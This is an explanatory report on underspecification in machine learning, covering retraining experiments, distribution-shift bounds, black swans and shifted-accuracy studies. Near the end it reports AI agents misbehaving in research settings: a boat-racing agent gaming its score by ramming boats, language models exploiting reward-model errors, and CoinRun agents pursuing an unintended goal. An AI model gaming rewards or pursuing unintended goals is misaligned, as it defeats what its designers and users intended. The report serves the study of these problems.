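# Underspecified machine-learning models and their failures on rare or unseen inputs

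## What underspecification means and what an average-case test can promise

A procedure for training and testing a machine-learning model is underspecified if it could return many different models that score equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program fits to a large collection of examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the things in them. Plentiful examples leave the program little freedom, but where examples are sparse or missing, the model's behaviour depends on choices that developers make mostly for convenience, such as the form of the function, the order of the examples and the random numbers from which training starts.

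The idea is older than modern neural networks. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote of a "Rashomon effect", named after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. The definition that follows comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), by forty researchers mostly at Google. They found the problem in image, medical and language models by retraining them with small changes. It matters for safety because equally good models tend to behave differently on unusual inputs, where the consequences can be most serious. Researchers have demonstrated such failures and studied ways to estimate them before release, train against them and catch them in use.

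### The definition

Let P stand for the training distribution: the source, with its frequencies, from which the training examples come. Each example pairs an input x with a correct output y. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) scores the answer of a model f, and in the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The model's expected risk, or average-case performance, is its mean loss over the training distribution:

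R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], for (X, Y) drawn at random from P.

Developers know P only through samples, so they estimate this number with a held-out test. They set aside some examples at random, train on the rest, and measure the mean loss on the examples they set aside. D'Amour and colleagues describe a good result as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from P. The contract does not cover performance on any particular input or on data from other distributions.

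Now let F be the class of functions from which training picks, for instance every setting of a given network's parameters. The near-optimal set F∗ holds all the models that the procedure could return with practically the same risk:

F∗ = {f in F that the procedure could return, with R_P(f) within ε of the lowest risk it can reach}.

The procedure is underspecified if F∗ has many members. D'Amour and colleagues say only that the risks are similar; the tolerance ε is this report's way of expressing that. In practice, ε cannot be very small because scores vary between training runs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to an existing calculation of how often medical-imaging papers wrongly report that a new model beats an old one, and finds that such claims need stronger evidence as a result.

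Having many members in F∗ is harmless by itself. Renumber the neurons of a network and its parameters change while its outputs stay the same. The trouble starts when the members have different inductive biases, the tendencies that decide a model's output where the data do not. A toy case shows how little it takes. Suppose each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, the correct output always equals x₁, and in the training distribution x₂ happens always to equal x₁. Then every model of the form

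f(x) = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

has zero loss, whatever the value of a. Present an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the output is a, which could be anything. The correct model (a = 1) belongs to F∗, but nothing in the training data or the held-out test favours it.

Writing for practitioners in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) define underspecification as the gap between the requirements people have in mind for a model and those their procedure enforces. To check an unenforced requirement, a developer needs a stress test, which probes one behaviour that the held-out test does not check. In the toy case, a single input with x₁ ≠ x₂ would be enough. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises this as finding the smallest stress test that decides between two candidates that fit the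 data equally well. But someone has to know which behaviour to probe. In one experiment in *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026), two models matched on held-out data and degraded similarly when the researchers added noise to the inputs. They still assigned systematically different values to the same quantity once the data drifted over time, so an ordinary robustness check would have passed them both.

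### Two neighbouring problems

A model can also fail in use because a misleading cue helps it predict the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and give the example of a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, so the ink carried real information, and a model that ignored it would have scored worse. The same problem arises in the toy case if x₁ is a noisy predictor of the answer and x₂ supplies some of the missing information. The desirable model then falls outside F∗, and more data from the same clinics would only strengthen the reliance on ink.

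Retraining helps to distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict. Two models from the same procedure should show the same defect under a structural conflict, but they can differ under underspecification. Variation between retrained models therefore shows underspecification, but agreement doesn't rule it out, since a procedure may consistently produce the same wrong member of F∗. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues treat their retraining experiments as a conservative indicator. They also report that where there is no structural conflict, imposing the right inductive bias need not reduce performance on the held-out test.

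Underspecification also differs from a wrongly specified objective, which rewards the wrong behaviour. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes a boat-racing game in which a program earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. The designers wanted it to finish the race, but the score did not measure that. The training signal rewarded bad behaviour that was visible on familiar inputs, and the remedy is a better score. Under underspecification, the score may be sensible, but good and bad models can earn the same one.

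### Two epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues give an example in which nothing else goes wrong. The SIR model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R). Its parameter β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease, and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. The number of infected people changes at the rate

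dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D.

The researchers generated artificial data from this model, so the form of the function was correct by construction, and had a learning program estimate β and D from the early infection counts. In the early weeks almost everybody is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − 1/D)·I. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. In practice, the early counts determine only this difference, and many pairs of β and D that give the same difference fit the counts about equally well.

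Two epidemic models can have different parameters but the same early growth rate. In one, β = 0.6 and D = 2, so the disease spreads fast but people also recover fast. In the other, β = 0.15 and D = 20. Both have a growth rate of 0.1 a day, which doubles infections about every seven days. If each starts with ten infected people in a city of a million, both give about 200 current infections on day 30, and they differ by roughly one person. That difference is too small to detect in real case counts or in a held-out test on randomly chosen early days.

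The peaks are another story. Infections stop growing when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/(βD), and solving the equations up to that moment gives the share of the population then infected:

peak share = 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD).

A hospital planner would want to know which disease it is, because the peaks differ twentyfold. For the fast disease, βD is 1.2 and the peak is 1.5% of the city, about 15,000 people. For the slow one, βD is 3 and the peak is 30%, or 300,000 people.

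The learning program starts from a guess at D and adjusts both parameters step by step until the curve fits, so the starting guess determines which well-fitting pair it finds. When D'Amour and colleagues varied the starting value, the forecasts varied widely, and some had peaks orders of magnitude apart. The distribution from which they drew the starting values shaped the distribution of the forecasts. If a modeller ran the program a thousand times and published the spread, it would therefore largely reflect their own guesses about D. Epidemiologists get round this by using other data. Studies of how long patients stay infectious constrain D, and surveys of social contact constrain β.

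### How an average hides rare inputs

The two epidemics diverge on data from the future. Models can diverge just as completely on inputs that already belong to the training distribution, provided those inputs are rare enough. Let f and g agree everywhere except on a region A that has probability one in a million under P. Their risks then differ by

R_P(f) − R_P(g) = P(A) × (mean loss of f on A − mean loss of g on A).

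With losses between 0 and 1, the bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the difference is at most 0.000001, even if f is right on every input in A and g is wrong on all of them. Both models are therefore in F∗ for any realistic tolerance.

A test will seldom reveal this. Suppose it has 50,000 examples, the size of the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. The chance that it contains at least one input from A is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^50,000, or about 5%. If one turns up, it shifts the score by 0.002 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample mean strays from the true mean, gives the score a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, about 300 times that shift. Yet a system that handles a billion requests a day, distributed as in training, meets about a thousand inputs from A every day.

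A 0-to-1 loss counts a fatal mistake and a trivial one alike. A loss that weights errors by severity corrects this flaw in the definition of risk, but an average-case test still estimates that risk poorly. If a failure on A counts a million times as much as an ordinary error, its true contribution to the expected risk is a million times one in a million, or 1, which is no longer negligible. Yet a test of 50,000 examples will estimate that contribution as exactly 0 about 95% of the time, and as 20 or more the rest of the time. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, concludes more generally that when losses have a long tail, evaluations should measure the tail, which the mean does not summarize.

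### No failures in n trials

When a system has not failed in testing, statisticians can use a simple rule to bound its failure rate. If the system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to fellow surgeons, some of whom were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They state that the rule is valid for n above 30.

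By this rule, a model that makes no errors on the test of 50,000 examples may still fail up to six times in 100,000 uses. At a billion uses a day, that allows up to 60,000 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million trials without an error, and a single error among them would raise the limit by more than half. Civil aviation designs for a catastrophic-failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. Demonstrating that by counting alone would take three billion flight-hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Navaie cites the aviation figure only as an analogy, because AI systems lack the accident statistics, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that would make such a threshold meaningful.

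The rule also requires that the trials be independent, that they come from the same distribution as later use, and that somebody recognise a failure when it happens. These conditions are easy to overlook when the record is good. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can comprehensively assure the safety of a general-purpose system that accepts any text. Some methods estimate smaller failure rates from fewer trials, but they rely on assumptions about how failures behave.

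### When the inputs change

Suppose, then, that the model meets inputs from a different distribution Q. The most tractable version of this is covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the relation between an input and its correct output stays as it was. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes the usual way of handling it, through the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which says how many times more common an input is in use than in training. If the ratio is finite everywhere, the risk after the shift is a reweighted version of the risk before it:

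R_Q(f) = E[w(X)·ℓ(f(X), Y)], for (X, Y) drawn from P.

If no input is more than B times as common in use as in training, then R_Q(f) ≤ B·R_P(f). If B = 5, a model with 1% error on the training distribution errs at most 5% of the time in use. If B = 100, the bound is 100%, which every model satisfies.

A model can reach this bound. If the probability of region A rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, then w = 10,000 there, and the risk of a model that fails on A and nowhere else rises from 0.000001 to 0.01, the full factor that the bound allows. The guarantee is weaker still in practice, because developers have to estimate R_P from a finite test. By the rule of three, a test of 50,000 examples with no errors puts the error rate below 0.00006. Multiplying that by 10,000 guarantees only that the failure rate under the new conditions is below 60%.

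For inputs that training could never produce, p(x) is zero and the ratio has no finite value. The way to keep a valid bound is to split the inputs:

R_Q(f) ≤ B·R_P(f) + Q(inputs whose ratio exceeds B).

Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020), in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, link bounds of this kind to measures of overlap between two distributions. On the part of Q that P does not cover, the bound must use the maximum loss, 1. If a fifth of the inputs in use fall there, the bound on the error rate is at least 20%, regardless of the held-out score or the size of the test. If all of them do, the bound is 100%, which holds for any model.

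Reweighting the test examples cannot make up for inputs missing from the test set. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that where the source fails to cover the target, source data may not be enough to estimate the target risk consistently without further assumptions. Difficulties remain even with full coverage. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider an operator who must answer at least a given share of requests while keeping errors among the answers below a given level. They prove that if the operator knows only an upper bound on the density ratio, no procedure can certify in general that these requirements are met, at any sample size. In their simulated audit of 1,024 settings, a method that knew the exact ratio issued a certificate in 583, while a usable method that had to estimate the ratio did so in 8.

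Models often do well on inputs unlike any in their training data, even when the held-out score gives no useful bound on their error there, because the function they have learned happens to extend correctly to those inputs. But the reason for expecting this has to come from a physical law, knowledge of causes, or a stress test in the new conditions, rather than from the held-out score.

### Rare, absent and hostile inputs

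An input that is rare but possible under P has a small positive probability, so collecting more data will eventually turn it up, and targeted collection will do so sooner. Further sampling from P will not produce an input outside the training distribution. The two cases are not sharply separated, however. Almost every photograph differs from all earlier ones, yet models handle most new photographs without trouble. They can do so when the training data contained inputs that were similar in the features the model relies on, but in an underspecified problem, training does not determine which features those are.

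An adversary who discovers one input in A can send it a thousand times an hour, however rare it is in nature, so the rule of three no longer bounds how often the model fails. The attacker can also exploit the arbitrary choices of a particular training run. D'Amour and colleagues analyze this for a simple network whose first layer is random and never trained. Two such networks that differ only in their random numbers have indistinguishable error on ordinary inputs, but a small shift of the inputs designed against one of them can triple its error while barely affecting the other.

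Guarantees against arbitrary test inputs are possible if the learner may decline to answer. In the setting of *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), an adversary with unlimited computing power replaces a fraction γ of the test inputs with anything it likes, and the learner incurs a loss of α each time it abstains. The learner can hold its loss to about γα, the loss from abstaining on only the replaced inputs, plus a term that shrinks as the training data grow.

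### Black swans

Europeans believed that all swans were white, because they had seen no others, until they found black swans in Australia. In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) uses the name for events with three attributes: nothing in past experience convincingly points to their possibility, their impact is extreme, and afterwards people construct explanations that make them look predictable. Whether such an event is a surprise depends on the observer, and sometimes the event happens partly because it was unexpected. Taleb argues that the attacks of 11 September 2001 would not have happened if the risk had been reasonably conceivable the day before, because cockpit doors would have been locked.

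Hendrycks and colleagues brought the term "black swan" into machine-learning safety and gave it a more practical emphasis. They group black swans with tail risks, as unusual and extreme events that a deployed system has to withstand, and drop Taleb's point about hindsight. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to odd market conditions, set off a feedback loop and erased a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. They treat deliberate attack as a separate problem, though an attacker may well strike during a crisis. They also distinguish long-tail events from "unknown unknowns", which are hazards that nobody has identified. The two often coincide, but not always. For example, the stock-market crash of 1987 was an extreme event that a few people had seen coming. For a single model, a black swan input is a rare or unseen input with large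 consequences, for which neither the training data nor the tests prepared the model.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that black swan events can arise in an unchanging world, not only in a changing one as is usually assumed, when people misjudge both how likely an event is and how bad it would be. They model an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. They define a black swan as an event that people treat as impossible although it has a small but positive probability, and whose true reward is far worse than people perceive. The distortions they assume do not change the best plan when there is a single decision or only two states, but can change it when there are three states and two steps. Longer experience does not eliminate the gap between perceived and real value, because the agent's estimates converge on the world as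 perceived.

Their leading example is Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed within 72 hours in 2008 while, by their account, only investors' perception of it changed. The example is awkward because a bank depends on its lenders' confidence, so a change in perception also changes its circumstances. The region A is a cleaner example. The distribution P stays fixed, developers may record the failure rate as zero when a test finds no failures, and capping the loss at 1 understates the harm.

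Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, build on this work to call black swans inevitable in any sufficiently rich environment. The theorem they rely on shows only that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a mistaken picture of the world that leads to disaster. Whether the people deploying a given system hold such a picture depends on them and their evidence.

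## Image, medical and language models retrained with a new random seed

If a training procedure is underspecified, running it again will often reveal this. The seed is a number that determines the random starting parameters and the order of the examples, and people choose it for reasons unrelated to the task. D'Amour and colleagues (2022) retrained image, medical and language models with a new seed or a similarly arbitrary change. They confirmed that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, then compared them on stress tests.

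The researchers looked for large differences between the copies on the stress tests, for instance relative to those on the held-out test. Where they had enough copies, they also checked that held-out scores did not predict these differences. If the scores did predict them, some copies would simply be better models than others, and a stricter tolerance on held-out scores would separate them. Finally, the differences had to be systematic, meaning larger than random errors would produce.

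### Fifty copies of one image classifier

D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. On average the copies classified 75.9% of the validation images correctly, with a standard deviation between copies of 0.11 percentage points. They then stress-tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which contains the same images with artificial damage such as blur or simulated snow. On the most heavily pixelated images, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. If each copy made its mistakes independently on the 50,000 images, the standard deviation would be at most 0.2 points, so random errors would explain little of the variation.

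Ordinary accuracy was little help in identifying the more robust copies. For every type of damage that the researchers report, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on that damage included zero. With only fifty copies, such an interval extends almost 0.3 either side of the estimate, so the study could have missed a weak correlation. Accuracy on one type of damage was also a poor guide to accuracy on another, which suggests that a single stress test is not enough.

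ObjectNet, a second stress test, shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Part of this gap comes from the choice of objects, since the copies disagreed on about 25% of the ImageNet images from the 113 classes that also appear in ObjectNet. Another part comes from low accuracy, because models that are usually wrong can give many different wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared the variation in the copies' total scores with the variation expected if errors were distributed among them at random. The variation was well above that level on ObjectNet (p = 0.002) but not on ImageNet (p = 0.203).

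### Why variation matters more than the drop

The fall from 75.9% to 19.7% is far larger than the spread between copies, but it is weaker evidence of underspecification. Pixelation destroys information, so any model would lose some accuracy. A drop that all copies share could also come from a structural conflict, such as the one over surgical ink. Neither explanation accounts for differences between copies that had the same design, training data and test images. If one copy does better than another on damaged images and equally well on ordinary ones, the training procedure can produce a more robust model without lowering its held-out score.

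On brightened images, the copies lost about 15 points on average, but the standard deviation across copies was only 0.3 points. The seed hardly affects the drop, and retraining doesn't show what causes it.

The seed accounts for a few points of the 56-point loss on pixelated images. Even a copy two standard deviations above the average would get only about 24.5% of them right. But developers also make arbitrary choices about how to represent the data, how to set the starting parameters and which optimisation method to use. D'Amour and colleagues conjecture that varying these as well would reveal a far larger set of near-optimal models.

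### Genes, eyes and hospital records

D'Amour and colleagues varied one such choice directly in their genetic experiment. A polygenic risk score adds up small contributions from many genetic variants to predict a trait. Some variants nearly always occur together, so modellers usually group them into clusters and keep one representative of each. The data give little reason to prefer one representative over another. The researchers built 1,000 scores with different representatives to predict pressure inside the eye, using data from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database.

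The scores performed similarly to one another on held-out British participants, but their performance varied much more on participants the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A standard rule for choosing representatives did slightly better than random choice on the British group and no better on the non-British group. These scores are linear models, so underspecification can occur without a deep network.

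The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. All ten started from the same network, pretrained on ImageNet, and differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts a network to a specific task. The stress test used a type of camera that was absent from training. Accuracy varied more between copies on this camera than on the ordinary test. The new camera had only 287 test images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, and a smaller sample would itself widen the spread, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for this (p = 0.007). For two of the copies, they also compared the predicted probabilities of disease with how often disease was present. The two copies' results were almost identical on the four familiar cameras but clearly different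 on the new one.

A similar experiment on photographs of skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Of the four skin types tested, only one showed more variation than sampling noise would readily explain (p = 0.03). Four independent comparisons would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 11% of the time, and the researchers call these findings exploratory.

Models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records can rely on the timing of blood tests even when they don't need it to predict well. Doctors order most routine blood tests in the morning and extra ones for patients who worry them, so the timing of a blood test reflects the hospital's routine as well as the patient's condition. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifteen models, with five seeds for each of three network types. They then shifted the recorded time of day in the test data and removed blood tests that had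 no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between models. Two models that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary check, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the held-out test data.

### Gender cues in BERT

BERT is a language model Google released in 2018. Its largest public version has 340 million parameters, which is small by current standards. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT from scratch on the same text and fine-tuned each copy twenty times for each task, which gave a hundred models per task.

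One task was to decide which person a pronoun refers to, and all the models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences that mention a profession and another person, worded so that the answer doesn't depend on the pronoun's gender. The researchers measured how far changing "he" to "she" moved a model's answer towards or away from each profession, then correlated these shifts with the share of women in the professions. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the hundred models. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among models of quite different types, so retraining one model changed its reliance on gender about as much as switching to another design.

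On a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, the corresponding correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On both tasks, the models' accuracy was only weakly related to their reliance on gender (rank correlations of 0.08 and 0.21), so a model can be accurate without relying heavily on the stereotype. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another, especially on pronouns. A company that fine-tunes one downloaded pretrained model many times will therefore miss much of the variation.

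Among BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, those that did better on the standard test also tended to do better on misspelled sentences, with rank correlations of about 0.4. For most other stress tests on that task, the correlation was close to zero.

### Accuracy on the line

These experiments compare models of nearly equal accuracy, and the results are more encouraging when the models differ widely in accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, on ordinary and shifted data. On many pairs of datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a line when their accuracy on shifted data was plotted against their accuracy on ordinary data. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the line accounted for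 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test. The corresponding figures were 99.6% for a new version of the ImageNet test and 98.4% for satellite photographs from later years.

Miller and colleagues rescale each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ, and the points then form a straight line. They use a simple model to show why a line should appear. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and the inputs x with label y are normally distributed in d dimensions, with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier that predicts the sign of θ·x, where θ has length 1, has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ).

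Now shift the data. Multiply μ by α, add a step of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiply σ by γ. The accuracy becomes

Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ)/(γσ)).

In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so θ·Δ is typically only about 1/√d. Dropping that term leaves

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy).

With α/γ = 0.7, an ordinary accuracy of 90% falls to 82%, 95% to 88%, and 99% to 95%. The models stay in the same order, and the best ones lose the least accuracy. If this held for all the shifts that matter, developers could choose a model by its held-out score, and underspecification would diminish as models improved.

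### Where the line fails

A line relating ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy can fit well despite the variation that D'Amour and colleagues found. For example, if shifted accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points across a mixed collection of models, and the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the line still accounts for 97% of the variance. But it can't help a developer choose between good models with nearly equal ordinary accuracy, because the scatter is unrelated to ordinary accuracy.

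Larger models are a more direct test of the objection. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image experiment with thirty copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a much larger network that Google had pretrained on 300 million images. The copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning.

| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
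|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The larger model was more accurate on every test, and pairs of copies disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet images, half as many as with the smaller model. So the objection is right about average accuracy. But the variation remained, and it more than doubled on the contrast and ObjectNet tests, even though the copies shared all their pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that as models grow, underspecified properties may account for more of the remaining room for improvement, but two model sizes are too few to establish such a trend.

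Miller and colleagues also report cases that do not follow the line. In one, models classify images of tissue from breast cancer patients by whether they contain tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals in the training data, accuracy on a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, so it cannot come from the seed alone. Strong data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of each image, reduced the variation considerably but did not eliminate it.

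In the derivation, the term θ·Δ is small because the shift does not depend on the classifier. The line can break if an adversary who knows θ points Δ directly against it, as D'Amour and colleagues did in their attack on a random network. It can also break without an adversary if the noise changes shape. When Miller and colleagues added noise of equal strength in all directions to the CIFAR-10 test images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% for noise that had the same pattern of correlations as the images.

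Models that are more accurate on ordinary data can be less accurate on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that this negative correlation can arise when training data is noisy and contains irrelevant "nuisance" features. They proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on shifted data under such conditions, and demonstrated the effect on synthetic and real datasets.

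Shortcuts can produce a similar reversal within a single training run. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) trained very small networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a coloured pixel in the corner that always indicated the answer. In many runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together for a long time before accuracy without it collapsed. In other runs that differed only in their seed, no lasting gap appeared before training ended. Longer training moved some of these models off the line, whereas Miller and colleagues had found that it moves a model along the line.

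Monin could partly predict the collapse from measurements on the training distribution, such as the network's confidence and the size of its parameter changes. A simple predictor was right in 71–74% of cases on a balanced set, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy fell to 58% on a different type of network, so it is not yet reliable enough to serve as a practical warning.

A developer can also check for a linear relationship between accuracy in the original and new conditions without knowing the correct answers in the new ones. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where this relationship holds, the rate at which pairs of models agree is also linearly related across the two conditions. Measuring agreement requires only the models' outputs.

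### Reward models

Few organisations could afford to train a leading language model fifty times, but developers can retrain some of the smaller models used to build it. One is the reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models that performed similarly on held-out comparisons could give very different scores to the answers of a language model trained to score highly on one of them. Training against one reward model did not reliably raise the score from another trained on the same data. The simple model of Miller and colleagues suggests that this case is hard because optimisation favours answers that a particular reward model overrates, so the shift in answers depends on that model's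 own errors.

Combining the scores of several reward models helped, especially when the models were pretrained with different seeds. It did not remove the problem, because all the models shared some errors.

### Two medical studies from 2025

Extra knowledge can resolve some of the ambiguity left by the data. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, and a standard model reached 0.77. But with all other features held fixed, its predicted survival was sometimes higher at more advanced cancer stages, contrary to what clinicians expect.

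The researchers asked five clinicians which features should only lower the chance of survival as they increase. They settled on nine, including age, cancer stage and the level of prostate-specific antigen, and trained a second model that had to follow this rule. Its AUC was also 0.77. The constraints improved accuracy with training sets of only 100 or 200 patients and made no difference with larger ones. This supports D'Amour and colleagues' claim that adding a missing requirement need not worsen performance on the ordinary test.

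The two models' predictions grew closer as the training set grew, then stayed a fixed distance apart. The unconstrained model still broke the clinicians' rules after training on 68,345 patients, even at feature values that were common in the data. One possible reason is that the check sets a feature to the same value for every patient, which creates combinations that seldom occur, such as an advanced stage with otherwise mild findings. The clinicians' rules could also be wrong for this selected group of patients. Vallon and colleagues excluded people who were alive but had less than ten years of follow-up, and say that this may have introduced some bias.

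In medical imaging, test sets are often so small that retraining visibly changes the ordinary score as well. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* cites earlier experiments in which the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points, and takes 1 point as typical. When a paper compares single runs of two methods, seed variation alone then gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, and using more test images does not reduce it.

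Even with an unlimited test set, a method that leads by 1 point would then have about a 24% chance of being worse on average over seeds. The lead would have to exceed 2.3 points to bring that chance below 5%. With realistic test sets, it would have to exceed 3 points, by the study's estimate. The study estimated seed variation from datasets of a few hundred patients, and its researchers expect the overall variation to be smaller in larger datasets.

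### Inconsistent answers from one model

A language model's answers can also vary without any retraining, because it usually generates them with some randomness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants of a question.

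This result concerns the consistency of a finished model, so it is not evidence that retraining would produce a different one. Some of the fall would occur even if errors were independent, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then answer four questions in a row correctly only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the figures do not estimate failure rates in everyday use. Consistency still matters to a user who needs the same task done correctly every time.

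Better models had a smaller gap between answering correctly at least once and doing so consistently. The gap ranged from 7.6 points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

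## Agents and language models that learned an unintended rule from ambiguous training

Retrained copies of a classifier can differ from one another on unfamiliar inputs. When two rules fit the training data equally well, however, training may instead produce the same unintended rule almost every time. The best-known demonstration comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A related effect appeared in large language models in 2025.

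### A coin at the end of every level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward on every training level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

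Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions but behaves as if it had a goal its designers did not intend. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a competent agent can do more harm than an incompetent one. Unlike in the boat-racing game, the reward was correct throughout.

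The success rate understates the problem, because an agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a rerun of the experiment, reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a script that alternated at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the difference. Langosco and colleagues similarly compared their agents with an agent that cannot see the coin. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

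Both "go right" and "go to the wall" are unintended rules that fit the training levels. To separate the two, the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest value just before the wall. In a single training run, the part of the network that chooses actions had learned "go right", while the critic had learned "go to the wall".

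In one maze experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and were then tested in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had given them no reason to prefer colour over shape, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer intended.

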